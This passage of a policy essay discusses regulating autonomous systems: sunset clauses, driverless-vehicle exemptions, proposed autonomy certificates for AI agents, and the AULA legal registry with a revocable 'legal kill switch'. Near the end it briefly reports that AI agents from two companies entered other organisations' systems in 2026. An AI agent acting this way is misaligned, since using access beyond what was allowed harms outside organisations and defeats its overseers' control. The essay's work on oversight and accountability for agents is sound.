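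A sunset clause makes a law or permission expire on a set date unless somebody renews it, so whoever wants it to continue has to make the case for it. But renewal can become routine. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire after four years, then made 14 of them permanent. From 1976, most American states passed laws that would abolish agencies unless the legislature renewed them, but many later dropped or suspended the renewal reviews, partly because they took so much time.

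Temporary permission also needs to last long enough for regulators to learn from it. The first waiver for warning beacons on driverless trucks lasted three months, which was too short. Zoox's two-year exemption gives NHTSA a better chance to learn, because the cars will be driving throughout.

### Certificates for AI agents

Most AI agents have no permit that a regulator could restrict. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose would come closest to one. Each would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit evaluator of AI models such as METR, or a commercial company.

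The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". This resembles a safety case, but in it the developer argues only that the agent will not act above a certain level of autonomy. A developer seeking level 3, for instance, would have to show that the agent consults its user as it works. The issuer would run private tests to check the developer's argument, and either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

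Changing the agent or its environment can void the certificate. If a developer gives a certified agent a new tool that can alter a database, the developer has to apply again, though the issuer could speed up the review of a minor change. This is a good rule, but developers change agents so often that many certificates would be out of date or the issuers would have a great many reviews to do.

The proposal is untested, and Feng and colleagues only sketch how to measure an agent's level. A commercial issuer would also have a reason to be lenient with the developers who pay it. Even an accurate certificate would show how much an agent involves its user, not how much harm it could do. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can make money by itself is hardly riskier than one that needs a user to click "approve" first.

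### Checking authority as an agent acts

An issuer grants a certificate before the agent starts work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes legal infrastructure that would check an agent's authority each time it acts. Current software can establish that an agent exists and has technical access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person validly gave it authority. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap".

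Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. An independent registry would link every agent to at least one identified person or organisation. Each agent would also have legal instruments attached to it, such as contracts written so that software can apply them. If a shop's agent tried to order 500 chairs, the system would identify who answers for the agent. It would also check whether the agent's instruments allow an order of that size and whether the law in force at that moment adds any conditions, then record its verdict. The shop could also revoke the agent's authority, which Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

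Software can easily check a spending limit, but a duty to take reasonable care is much harder to check, and a program interpreting it could make mistakes or be manipulated. Blycha and colleagues list several open questions, including empirical validation, a basis in legislation and a threat model, meaning an account of how attackers might defeat the system. Nobody knows yet whether the checks would be accurate or fast enough for ordinary business, because they haven't been tried.

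They also acknowledge that some participants may stay outside the framework, since a criminal is unlikely to register an agent. They suggest making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. That might stop an unregistered agent from buying chairs, but not from breaking into the shop's computers.

A registry would be more useful for the many ordinary agents whose owners are hard to trace than it would have been after the most serious incidents of 2026. In those cases, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, so it was clear which companies were responsible. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

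### What has to come first?

Some of the evidence a regulator needs comes only from trips, so the regulator cannot demand all of it before the first one. Before giving permission, it can insist that the company and the authorities are ready to collect the remaining evidence and act on it.

| Part | Ready before the first driverless trip | Learned only in service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Officials who can challenge it | Which hazards it left out |
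| Incident reports | A duty to report dangerous mistakes as well as crashes | Which small mistakes come before serious ones |
| Recorded data | A recorder, a storage period and access for the regulator | How closely the car's behaviour matches the simulations |
| Remote staff | Training, authority to stop the car and spare capacity | How many cars one person can really handle |
| Emergency access | A staffed phone line and a way to stop or move the car | How quickly a whole fleet clears a street |
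| Partial restrictions | The legal power and a test for lifting them | Whether a fix works |

Most of the middle column costs little compared with developing the car. California put much of it in place only after the freeway service began, and wrote several of the rules in response to failures that other regulators can now anticipate. Drills can also reveal some problems earlier. A city could have learned about the 53-minute wait by asking Waymo to clear a district during a simulated power cut.

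The same division works for AI agents. Before release, a developer can name a company responsible for the agent, keep a log that the agent cannot alter and build a way to cut off its access. The developer will learn how often the agent misuses that access only after release, so the agent should begin with tools that can do little damage.
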